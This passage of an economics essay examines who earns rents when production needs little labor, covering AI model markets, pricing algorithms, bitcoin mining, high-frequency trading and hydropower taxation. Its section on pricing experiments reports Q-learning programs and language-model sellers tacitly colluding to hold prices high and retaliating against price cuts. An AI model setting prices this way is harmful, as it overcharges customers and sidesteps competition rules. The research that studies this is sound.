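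Suppose the fixed cost of 400 pays for equipment that a firm can return at any time for a fair refund. An incumbent that charged 50 would lose its customers to a rival charging 49. The only safe price is about 4.2, where the incumbent sells 95.8 units and earns just enough to cover the 400. This is much better for customers than the price of 20 with four firms, because they pay for one set of equipment instead of four. If the 400 is sunk, though, Stiglitz's argument applies, and the same single firm can charge 50.

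Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and accepted that real markets rarely, if ever, reach it. Stiglitz points out that an airline can resell its planes but not its advertising or the work of planning its routes.

A company that rents chips by the hour to run another developer's open-weight model is fairly close to Baumol's ideal, because it can stop renting. Training a new model is a sunk cost even if the developer rents all the chips. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts a training job on 3,000 rented chips at about $1.6 million. Hit-and-run entry also requires the incumbent to respond slowly, but online sellers can change their prices in minutes. A newcomer could get around this by signing customers to long contracts before spending anything.

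Incumbents may also respond to entry by sharing the market at a high price, which pricing algorithms might learn to do without an explicit agreement. A race to become the monopolist can also use up the rent in advance, as with Schumpeterian rents. If five firms each spend 500 competing for 2,500, they earn nothing on average. Customers still pay 50, and the money the firms spent goes to their suppliers.

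### Rents along a chain

Customers usually need several things at once, such as a model and the chips to run it. Suppose a different firm controls each, and every unit of the service needs one unit of both. The customer pays the sum of the two prices. If the chip owner charges 20, the model owner earns the most by charging 40, which is half of what is left of 100. But the chip owner then wants to charge 30, and the two settle at 33.3 each. The total price is 66.7, customers buy 33.3 units, and each owner earns 1,111.

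| Who has market power | Total price | Chip owners' income | Model owners' income | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 66.7 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 556 |
| Chips only | 50 | 2,500 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Neither layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

If competition drives the price of models to zero, the chip owner raises its price to 50 and earns 2,500, more than the two owners together earned before. Customers also gain, because each owner had set its high price without counting the sales the other would lose. So a collapse in model prices can benefit customers and still move most of the rent to the chip layer.

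The total price is also 50 if one company owns both layers. Korinek and Vipra list this removal of multiple markups as a benefit of vertical integration, although an integrated company may also cut off its rivals' access to chips, data or customers.

Market power in one layer can take a scarcity rent away from another layer. Suppose forty competing owners have one unit of compute each, as in the earlier example where the price was 60. If models are free, the compute owners earn 2,400. But if a single firm controls the only useful model, it can charge 60 for the model alone. If compute is free, customers then want exactly forty units, so the compute owners earn nothing and the model owner earns the 2,400. If there were a second, equally good model, the compute owners could use it instead, and the rent would return to them.

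Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, reached a similar conclusion about inventions. When imitation is easy, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets, such as the factories, sales staff and service needed to bring the invention to customers. EMI, for example, invented the CT scanner but lost the market to companies with more experience selling and servicing medical equipment. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* adds that the outcome depends on whether an industry has settled on a standard design.

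Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's framework to generative AI and expect a few large companies to dominate. The economist Joshua Gans reduces their argument to two conditions for winning: the company can stop imitation, and nobody else holds an essential complementary asset. A model developer that can't stop imitation could still profit if it owned such an asset itself. *Up the Stack* therefore expects AI developers to look for lasting profits in work embedded in their customers' businesses and in products that are hard to leave, rather than in models, chips or data centers.

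The owner of one layer has a reason to make the next one cheap. In the table, the chip owner gains 1,389 when the price of models falls to zero, so it could spend 400 on training a model, give it away, and still gain 989. Meta's early decision to release its Llama models for free had a similar logic. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business, and a latecomer with a weaker model had few other ways to become relevant in the market. Azoulay and colleagues likewise think the best hope for open-source AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness against other incumbents.

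These calculations assume that the product stays the same. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models application companies that pay a provider both to fine-tune an AI model on their own data and to run it. Stronger price competition gives these companies less reason to improve their products, so they use less data for fine-tuning. The provider loses revenue from both services, and its profit can fall. Under the paper's assumptions, stronger competition on quality always raises the provider's profit.

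An AI model provider may also sell its own applications. In *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), this gives it a reason to offer rival applications worse service, even without raising the price it charges them. The incentive weakens if rivals can easily switch to another provider, which software that routes requests among several models helps them do.

### A usage fee and an access fee

Firms in the chain above choose only a price per unit. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a monopolist AI seller can charge its business customers both a usage fee for each unit they produce and a fixed access fee per firm. These customers sell different varieties of a product, and new firms enter until their profits just cover their fixed costs.

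A firm can refuse to adopt AI, in which case it pays neither fee but needs more workers. This limits what the seller can charge. Let c be the unit cost without AI, s the cost of the skilled labor that each unit still needs with AI, F a firm's other fixed costs, φ the access fee, and σ a measure of how readily customers switch between varieties. Firms adopt AI only if

usage fee ≤ c × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

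Athey and Scott Morton use the term "adoption frontier" for the highest usage fee that firms will accept at a given access fee. A higher access fee lowers this limit, and the seller usually charges right up to it.

To see what a price cap does, let c = 10, s = 2, F = 100 and σ = 3. Customers' total spending on the product is fixed at 12,000, and wages are also fixed, though they change in the full model. Firms then charge 1.5 times their unit cost, and a third of all spending goes to fixed costs, including access fees.

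| Rule | Usage fee | Access fee | Number of firms | AI seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.85 | 192 | 14 | 7,900 |
| Usage fee capped at 3 | 3 | 300 | 10 | 7,800 |
| No access fee allowed | 8 | 0 | 40 | 6,400 |
| Both restrictions | 3 | 0 | 40 | 4,800 |

Capping the usage fee costs the seller almost nothing, because the seller raises the access fee instead. Customers pay less per unit but have fewer varieties to choose from, and with these numbers the two effects cancel exactly. Banning access fees brings back the forty firms but more than doubles the usage fee. Customers are equally well off in the first three rows, and no better off than they would be without AI. They gain only when both restrictions apply, because firms' unit costs are then half what they were without AI and all forty varieties survive.

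Athey and Scott Morton rule out the case in which AI needs no labor. In the example, setting s to zero gives the seller 8,000 in usage fees at any point on the frontier, because AI is then the only running cost. The seller can keep raising the access fee, which drives out firms and moves its revenue toward the full 12,000. The formula assumes many small firms, so it breaks down before revenue reaches that level, but without labor costs a monopolist in AI can still take nearly everything that customers spend.

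The seller still can't charge too much, because buyers could go back to human workers. Wages therefore limit the price of AI here, whereas in Restrepo's model the cost of compute limits wages. As displaced workers accept lower pay, the most the seller can charge falls. This limit could disappear if people lost the necessary skills, and Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country may lose bargaining power in this way if it gives up production that is costly to rebuild. A competing AI seller or a good open model would limit the price more reliably.

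### Will a few companies dominate AI models?

Korinek and Vipra fear that the market for AI models could tip towards a monopoly. A developer pays for training once and can then use the same model for everything from copyediting to checking code, so its average cost falls as its sales grow. If training costs grow faster than the market, there is room for fewer developers over time. Suppose the market in the quantity-competition example doubles every year while the fixed cost triples. The number of firms the market can support drops from four to three after one year, two after two years, and one after three. If the market and the fixed cost grow at the same rate, there is still room for four. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster.

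Korinek and Vipra compare AI models with digital platforms, which often went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly rents. User inertia helps incumbents in both cases. But chatbot users gain little when other people join, whereas people join a social network because others are there. Data from users can improve a model, but they cite work by Gans showing that lagging firms may benefit more if extra data quickly becomes less useful.

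AI also has a feedback loop that platforms lack. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and so pull further ahead. This works only if progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that competition keeps AI developers' margins thin. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market dominated by OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users would prefer the best model's answer to the runner-up's only about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra describe this as close to Bertrand competition.

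Market shares have since spread out further. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent in three years, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. The sum of squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, fell by 54 percent to about 2,090, roughly what five equal firms would produce. The top four firms still had 81 percent of the market. Sutton's theory predicts roughly this combination of few firms, rapid entry and rising training costs.

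This leaves open who will earn rents later. Prices near running cost can't pay for training, so either prices have to recover, some developers have to leave, or someone has to keep covering the losses. Investors may do so because they hope to own the eventual monopoly. But xAI's rise suggests that any newcomer with enough money could threaten a monopolist, at least while money can buy the necessary chips and staff.

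### If AI makes entry cheaper

AI could also reduce the fixed cost by doing the engineering, legal work and marketing that a new company needs. If firms compete on quantity, cutting the fixed cost from 400 to 100 raises the number of firms from four to nine and halves the price to 10. At a fixed cost of 25, there are nineteen firms and the price is 5. Firms still have a 100 percent gross margin, but they earn less and less income from it.

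Entry seems most likely to remove margins in applications. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* finds that open models have already made entry much easier for application developers. *Photons = Tokens* argues that AI makes it cheaper to find suppliers, negotiate and write contracts, but does little to reduce physical costs. It therefore predicts very small firms at the top of the supply chain and very large ones at the bottom. If entry removed the small firms' margins, the large firms could charge more, unless they also faced competition.

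Cheaper entry does less to reduce margins in the other models. If firms expect a price war, even a smaller sunk cost keeps newcomers out. If they compete on quality, they may spend the savings on a better product. Markets may still become more contestable, because much of the work that AI can take over, such as planning and advertising, is an entry cost that a firm can't recover, whereas chips and buildings have some resale value.

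Whether new entrants can compete away an AI developer's margin depends largely on who can use the best AI for research. A newcomer can use the leader's model to catch up if the leader sells access to it, but if the leader keeps it in-house, AI lowers the cost of the next model only for the leader. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable tools, although they recognize that wider access could create safety risks.

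## Experiments with pricing algorithms and AI sellers

In a market with only a few firms, customers may get nearly all the gain from automation or very little of it, depending on whether the firms undercut each other or settle on a high price. Firms increasingly leave that decision to software. Researchers have built simulated markets to test whether pricing programs start the price wars that theory predicts or learn to avoid them.

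### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, started much of the debate by letting two learning programs compete. Each uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the present and future profit from charging each possible price in each situation. There are 15 possible prices, and a situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program keeps 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. It begins by picking prices at random, updates one estimate after each period, and increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. Nobody tells the programs what demand looks like or that cooperation might be profitable, and they can't communicate with each other.

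Each unit costs 1 to produce. The products differ slightly, so two sellers that compete in a single round would charge about 1.47 each, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured where profits ended up between these two outcomes:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In scaled units, each seller's profit is 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly, so each earns about 32 when the profit gain is 85 percent. With a profit gain of zero, each still earns 22.3, which may or may not cover its fixed costs.

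The programs reached profit gains of 70 to 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of settings for how they learned and experimented. High prices alone might mean only that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program typically responded by cutting its own price by 13 percent, from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then gradually returned to the old price, usually within five to seven periods. The price war cost the program that cut first 3 to 4 percent of its long-run profit, and more than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't retaliate, their profit gains were small.

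Economists call this tacit collusion, where the expectation of retaliation keeps prices high without any agreement. Antitrust policy mostly targets explicit agreements, so it largely does not cover programs that never communicate.

An early objection was that the programs learn too slowly to matter. With typical settings they needed 850,000 periods to settle down, which is about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Prices began to rise much sooner, and firms could train their programs before using them. But what a program learned with one rival was of limited use against another. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. The programs then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

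### Language models as sellers

Large language models are already trained, so they can set prices without a long learning period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent received its unit cost, up to 100 periods of data on prices and its own sales, and notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation, price wars or that the competitor was also software.

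Small differences in the wording of the instructions had large effects. One version warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while the other pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and profits were close to the monopoly level. With the second, the profit gain was still about 55 percent. When asked whether undercutting sells more, agents given the first wording answered correctly in all 20 tries, so they didn't lack the information in the second.

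The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and replayed early periods. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. This is good evidence that the notes influence prices, though the effect explains only part of the gap.

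A seller has some reason to choose the wording that hints at undercutting. When one agent had this wording and its rival had the other, both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the hint charged less than its rival and earned more. If both sellers choose the hint, they lose some of their joint profit, though far from all of it.

Newer models give mixed results. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first wording. The average price was 1.79, and the profits imply a gain of about 43 percent. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in the same market. The table shows some of their results next to those for Q-learning.

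| Pricing program | Profit gain with two sellers | Profit gain with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −30% | −55% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −220% | −157% |

Most of the small open models earned less than the competitive profit, and the figures for Llama-3.1 8B imply that it lost money on its sales. More capable models therefore do not necessarily benefit customers. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Lee and Park ran each model only six times with three sellers and the runs varied widely. Adding a third seller lowered the profit gain of all three proprietary models, but none fell to the competitive level.

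### What breaks the high prices

Most of these experiments match a program against a copy of itself. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that real sellers differ more from one another. In their experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, two identical agents with long-term goals charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10 percent when one agent pursued only short-term profit, and to 7 percent when one had less data on its competitor's prices. When an agent competed against a Q-learning program, the markup was between 2 and 8 percent.

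Differences in model size didn't help customers. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger led, the smaller followed, and prices stayed 21 percent above the competitive level. Sellers also won't necessarily use different pricing agents, since many may buy the same one from the same company.

The number of sellers also affected prices, though not linearly. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, three identical agents charged 36 percent above the competitive price, four charged 11 percent above it and five only 3 percent. Adding sellers seems to reduce profits less when the sellers are Q-learning programs, since four of them still achieved a profit gain of 56 percent.

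When products are identical, the choice of algorithm can determine whether sellers earn any margin. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination. One algorithm often kept prices up. Of the 21 pairings without it, 20 ended with prices near cost after ten million periods. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had found a profit gain of more than 77 percent for Q-learning, even with identical products, but that result is too narrow to support the general conclusion that algorithms collude.

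Slow learning can also hurt customers. Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own results typically took 600,000 periods to bring the price down, so customers could overpay for years. Algorithms that also used the competitor's prices brought the price down within 10,000 periods.

Bichler and colleagues found that how language models set prices depends heavily on the information they receive. Agents that saw every past price and chose a new one each period kept prices high, even with identical products. Agents that received only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 periods drove the price down almost to cost. Against standard algorithms, the second kind earned more than 70 percent of all profits in 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting. A firm might therefore adopt an AI seller because it competes well, and only later face a market where every seller has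 one.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real sellers is scarcer. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread.

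A station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which affect many stations at once and depend less on conditions around any one of them.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors found that margins rose by 9 percent after gas stations with local competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't rise at stations without competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 28 percent if both did. An increase of that size would raise a margin of 8 cents a liter to about 10 cents.

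If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Clark and Ershov conclude that it may have softened competition. This fits the simulations, in which both sellers must keep the price up. But Clark and Ershov inferred which stations used the software, no one can tell from prices alone how it worked, and a higher margin isn't necessarily rent.

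### AI agents that buy

Software can also work for customers. Suppose a customer would give up $5 to avoid the trouble of comparing sellers. The customer won't leave a seller to save $3, so every seller can charge a little more than it otherwise would. An AI agent that compares all offers with almost no effort removes this pricing power, which is why *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists easier search among the ways agents could intensify competition.

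But cheaper search doesn't have to hurt sellers. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) models customers who look at more products when inspection costs less, so more of them find something worth buying. Customers gain, and so do sellers as a group. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a shopping agent may lower both prices on a platform or raise both. Prices can rise, for example, when the agent finds each customer a product that suits them so well that a small discount elsewhere no longer tempts them.

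Sellers can also respond by changing what they charge for. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played six sellers and 200 customers. The sellers charged about $70 a day, less than their cost of $80, and made up the difference with a refueling fee and an add-on that customers paid for unless they canceled it. Half the customers then received an AI assistant that could cancel the add-on for them.

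When sellers couldn't respond, the assistants saved their users $13.7 per rental day. When sellers could respond, they cut their fees but raised the daily rate by $4.4, and the saving fell to $8.7. Only $5.0 of this came from cheaper rentals, and the other $3.7 came from assistants making sure that their users had a car instead of paying $120 for taxis. Sellers recovered a little over half of the fee revenue they had lost, so the assistants reduced sellers' margins, but by much less than one would expect from the $13.7 saving.

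Huang and Xiao had expected people without assistants to pay $3.6 more because of the higher daily rate. These people paid only $0.4 more, too little to distinguish from zero, because sellers had reduced the fees for everyone. These amounts may not carry over to real customers. The simulated customers read the small print on over 80 percent of days, whereas at most 1 percent of real shoppers open a license agreement. Real sellers may also make cancelling harder. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the success rate for cancelling with an assistant fell from 97 to 13 percent.

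An agent that bargains might also reveal how much its customer is willing to pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes a test in which an AI buyer shops for headphones with only a verbal description of the person it represents. Another model then reads the buyer's conversation with an AI seller and estimates the most that person would pay, which ranges from $50 to $500. A seller that could do this accurately would have a reason to charge each customer close to their limit. This would work only if the customer had no better offer, so an agent that also searches other sellers could limit the harm from what its bargaining reveals.

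### From a simulated market to an economy

These simulations do not include free entry, in which high profits attract new sellers. Calvano and colleagues did let one seller enter and leave the market at random, and the profit gain fell below 60 percent.

With free entry, even perfect collusion might leave almost no rent. In the earlier example, demand is 100 − Q and each firm has a fixed cost of 400. If all firms kept the price at 50, they would share 2,500, enough to cover the fixed costs of six firms and leave each with about 17. Customers would pay 50 instead of the 20 that four competing firms would charge, and nearly all of the sellers' income would pay for duplicate models and equipment. In practice, six sellers might fail to keep the price at 50, since five of the agents in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues already charged close to the competitive price.

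The experiments also hold unit costs and demand constant. In a whole economy, suppliers of scarce chips or power could take part of the sellers' margin, and customers would have less to spend if automation replaced their jobs. The simulations can therefore show that sellers may keep a margin without employing anyone, but they can't show who ends up with the money.

Experiments also cannot show how many markets work this way. Fish and colleagues cite research on American firms' hiring and accounts, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Collusion would produce that pattern, but so would firms learning more about what customers will pay, or firms with growing market power buying the software first.

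## Industries that already produce with almost no labor

Bitcoin mining, high-frequency trading and hydropower need very few workers for the money they handle. Unlike simulated sellers, firms in these industries have to buy equipment, find sites and satisfy investors, so suppliers and landlords can end up with the income rather than the firms themselves. Who earns the rents in each industry depends on whether new firms can enter and which inputs are in fixed supply.

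### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central operator. Firms called miners maintain its record of payments, using machines that make random guesses at a numerical puzzle. About every ten minutes, one miner finds a solution, adds a block of payments to the record, and earns 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees from users. The number of new bitcoins per block halves roughly every four years.

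Cryptocurrency mining uses very little labor. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) includes a 2024 survey in which electricity made up 81.1 percent of miners' cash costs, so all other costs, including staff, came to less than a fifth. The product is identical whoever makes it, and anyone who can pay for a machine and electricity can start mining.

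In most industries, more producers means more output. Bitcoin's software prevents this by adjusting the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, so that blocks keep arriving every ten minutes however many machines are guessing. A miner's revenue therefore depends on everyone else's machines:

revenue per unit of computing power = total reward / total computing power

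The reward for mining Bitcoin is about 450 new bitcoins a day. A million identical machines would each earn 0.00045 bitcoins a day. If miners plugged in another million, each machine would earn half as much, and the total would not change.

The adjustments in November 2026 show this. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) describes a cut on November 14, which by itself raised the revenue of every running machine by about 10 percent. When difficulty rose by 7.61 percent on November 27, revenue per unit of computing power fell by 7.08 percent, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

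Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, used this rule to test the theory of free entry. Since 2013, miners have mostly used chips that are useless for anything else, so the price of a machine is a sunk cost. Miners buy new machines only when revenue per unit of computing power is high enough to cover the cost of the machines. The added machines raise the difficulty of mining and push that revenue down, so free entry caps it.

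Suppose the total reward is worth $30 million a day, and a new machine must earn $10 a day to cover its price, its electricity and investors' required return. The reward then supports three million machines. If the price of bitcoin doubles, each machine earns $20 a day, and the extra $10 is a quasi-rent that lasts until another three million machines arrive. If the price then falls back, six million machines earn $5 each. Nobody would buy a new machine to earn that, but owners keep running the ones they have as long as $5 covers the electricity.

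The ceiling also falls as machines improve. Prat and Walter estimate that the price of a given amount of computing power fell by more than half each year from late 2014 to early 2017.

For each of two periods between 2011 and 2017, Prat and Walter estimated only the height of this ceiling on revenue and how fast it fell. Given the reward in dollars and the computing power on the first day, their model closely tracked the growth of computing power. In the second period, it also predicted data that they had not used to fit it. It did worse around the 2016 halving and after very sudden price rises, because miners could not get new machines quickly enough after those rises. The test leaves out the period when miners switched to specialized chips. The model's fit is unusually good evidence that entry limits revenue, though Prat and Walter observed computing power rather than miners' accounts.

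Miners with lower costs can still earn a rent. In the model in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021), free entry makes miners' total spending equal the total reward if they all have the same costs, but if costs differ, the more efficient miners earn larger profits. Electricity prices in the Cambridge survey ranged from 2 to 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a difference that matters greatly when revenue is low.

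*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) compares a newer machine, which would have earned $5.14 a day on December 6, 2026, with an older one, which would have earned $2.28. The table shows what remains after paying for electricity at Belov's price of 5 cents and at the lowest and highest prices in the survey.

| Electricity price per kWh | Newer machine, per day | Older machine, per day |
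|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $3.39 | $0.96 |
| 5 cents | $0.77 | −$1.03 |
| 6.5 cents | −$0.55 | −$2.02 |

A cryptocurrency miner with cheap power earns a rent much as the owner of the best land does in Ricardo's theory. The miner keeps this rent only until the power contract expires, because the supplier can then raise the price.

### Miners' margins and their suppliers

In June 2024, with bitcoin at about $63,000, the typical miner in the Cambridge survey had a margin of 37.6 percent after electricity and 23.0 percent after all cash costs. These margins don't subtract the cost of the machines, so they may include no rent.

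Bitcoin's price then doubled, briefly passing $125,000 in October 2025, but growth in computing power absorbed most of the benefit (TheEnergyMag, *From Exahash to Gigawatt*, 2026). By December 2025, new machines took more than 1,000 days to pay for themselves (TheEnergyMag, *Miner Weekly*, 2025), but the next halving was only about 850 days away.

Prices fell soon after the boom, leaving miners with too many machines. The asset manager CoinShares estimates that publicly listed miners spent an average of $79,995 in cash to produce each bitcoin in the last quarter of 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Bitcoin Miners Face Worst Profit Squeeze in 2 Years*. Bitcoin fell as low as $68,000 in early 2026. At that price, a miner with the same costs would have lost about $12,000 on every coin, not counting the cost of the machines.

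Miners measure revenue per petahash per second, which is a million billion guesses a second. Harper and Farahani report in *Hashprice At All Time Lows* that a machine with that much computing power earned $35.06 a day on November 22, 2025. Belov reports that it earned only $19.04 on December 6, 2026, a record low. When some miners switch off their machines, the difficulty falls and the others earn more. But forecasters expected the next adjustment to cut the difficulty by 6.59 percent, which would by itself raise daily revenue only to about $20.

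Much of the money went to miners' suppliers. Nic Carter, an investor in the industry, estimates that miners spend about 50 percent of their revenue on electricity over the long run, and cites two other estimates of 43 and 70 percent. For the newer machine in Belov's example, electricity took 85 percent of revenue. In the published version of their paper, Prat and Walter (2021) find that miners also invested a significant share of their rewards in equipment and that they gained only a limited amount from creating new bitcoins.

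The equipment makers have few competitors. Machines from Bitmain provided 82 percent of the computing power in the Cambridge survey, and those from MicroBT another 15 percent. New manufacturers need a lot of capital, expertise and access to chip factories. When bitcoin's price rises and miners rush to buy machines, a dominant manufacturer can charge more for them and take part of the miners' quasi-rent. But a large market share doesn't necessarily mean a large rent, because a company whose chips are only slightly better may win most of the market by setting its price just low enough to beat its rivals, which limits its rent to the value of that small advantage.

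Mining pools are a clearer case of concentration without much market power. A pool combines many miners' guesses and divides the reward, which gives each miner a steadier income. Four pools coordinate more than three quarters of the computing power used for mining. But a miner can switch to another pool almost instantly, so a pool that charged too much would quickly lose its members.

Bitcoin mining is a good test of whether entry removes producers' rents but a poor test of whether customers gain, because the software fixes the supply of new bitcoins and better machines can't increase it. Extra computing power benefits users by making the payment record harder to attack, but miners may spend far more on security than users would choose to pay for.

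Many miners also own large power connections and sites where AI data centers could go, and these turned out to be more valuable than their mining machines, whose chips can't run AI models. The Block's *Bitcoin miners face breakeven pressure as AI pivot accelerates, CoinShares says* reports that some listed miners might get as much as 70 percent of their revenue from AI by the end of 2026. According to TheEnergyMag, some of the largest miners were already treating mining as a legacy business in 2025 and gradually replacing it with AI data centers.

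The income from AI data centers may include a rent on the power connection. It is a quasi-rent if other companies can eventually get their own connections, though a miner that has signed a long lease with an AI company could keep collecting it after they do.

### High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use software to buy and sell shares in tiny fractions of a second. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) focuses on latency arbitrage, the part of this business in which firms race to react to public information.

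Suppose somebody is offering 1,000 shares at $100 each when news arrives that makes them worth $100.10. The first firm to accept the old offer takes $100 from the seller. If one firm is always fastest, it wins every race, but if ten firms are equally fast, each wins a tenth of the races and earns an average of $10 per race.

The prize depends on how far the share price moves, so it stays the same when rivals catch up. With 1,000 such races a day, each of the ten firms earns $10,000 a day before costs. A firm that fell behind would earn nothing, so it is worth paying almost $10,000 a day to keep up. Competition can therefore shift the traders' profit to whoever sells them speed. It is hard to know how far this has happened because many of the largest trading firms are private.

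Stock exchanges sell speed to trading firms through fast data feeds and colocation, which lets a firm put its computers near the exchange's own. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main American exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from these services in 2015. Assuming growth of 10 percent a year, they put the figure for 2022 at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

Exchanges earn much less from trading itself. The average fee is $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade, or 0.0001 percent of the price of a $100 share. American rules let every stock trade on every exchange and prohibit an exchange from completing a trade at a worse price than another exchange offers. Traders can easily go wherever the total cost is lowest, so exchanges compete on fees much like the firms in Bertrand's price war. But each exchange has a monopoly on fast access to its own market.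 Only Nasdaq can sell space next to Nasdaq's servers, and that space gives no advantage in a race to trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

Exchanges defend these charges by arguing that trading and data are joint products, and that competition for trades therefore limits what they can earn from the two combined. This argument has some force, because Budish and colleagues find that most exchanges charge their largest traders slightly negative fees, so income from speed may help pay for running the market. Their estimates also measure revenue rather than profit, so they do not show how much is rent.

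Exchanges' response to a proposed reform is indirect evidence of a rent. An exchange could process orders in batches at very short, regular intervals, so that being a millionth of a second faster would rarely matter. In the model, the first exchange to do this attracts more trades and can charge higher fees. If others copy it, trading fees fall back to the competitive level, and the exchanges also lose their income from speed. This leaves them all worse off than before, so they share an interest in keeping the speed race going. Large exchanges had not adopted the reform when Budish and colleagues wrote. This fits their explanation, although exchanges might also hesitate to replace a trading system that works.

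The race also costs investors who take no part in it. People who offer to trade must protect themselves against losing races, so they offer other investors worse prices. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that latency arbitrage accounts for about 20 percent of trading volume and makes markets 17 to 33 percent less liquid, depending on the measure.

Trading is an imperfect guide to industries that make things. The winner's $100 in the example was someone else's loss, and faster computers don't create more shares. In an ordinary industry, the same spending on equipment would at least increase output.

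### Hydropower

A hydropower plant needs few workers once it is built, and its water costs nothing. Other companies can build wind farms or gas plants, but they can't create another river with a large drop and a reliable flow. The market price of electricity usually has to cover the running cost of more expensive plants, so a good hydropower site can earn a scarcity rent for decades.

A hydropower plant that sells 100 million kilowatt-hours a year at 0.50 Norwegian kroner each has revenue of 50 million kroner. If running costs are 5 million and another 20 million goes to maintaining the dam and paying investors their required return, the remaining 25 million is rent. If the price of electricity doubles while the plant's output and costs stay the same, revenue rises to 100 million and rent triples to 75 million.

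Norway taxes the resource rent from hydropower separately from ordinary profit. According to Energifakta Norge's *Taxation of the power sector*, hydropower plants pay the same tax on profits as other businesses, and those with generators of at least 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) also pay a resource rent tax. The taxable rent is broadly the value of the electricity minus the cost of producing it, including investment. Licence fees and obligatory sales of power add to what the public receives, and the municipalities that host the plants get a significant share of the tax revenue.

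The law firm BAHR's *State Budget 2026* gives the ordinary tax rate as 22 percent and the combined rate as 67 percent, so the rent tax adds 45 percentage points. If the combined rate applies to the whole rent in the example, the public gets 16.75 million of the 25 million kroner and the owner keeps 8.25 million. When the electricity price doubles, the owner keeps 24.75 million, and so still has a good reason to produce when electricity is most valuable.

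Some of this money goes back to electricity customers. The tax-news site RegFollower reports that high electricity prices have added 5 billion kroner to Norway's underlying public revenue in 2026, through value-added tax and the hydropower rent tax. That figure is only the increase, not the total the rent tax raises. Support for consumers costs 10 billion kroner and is one way for customers to share in a rent that competition can't remove.

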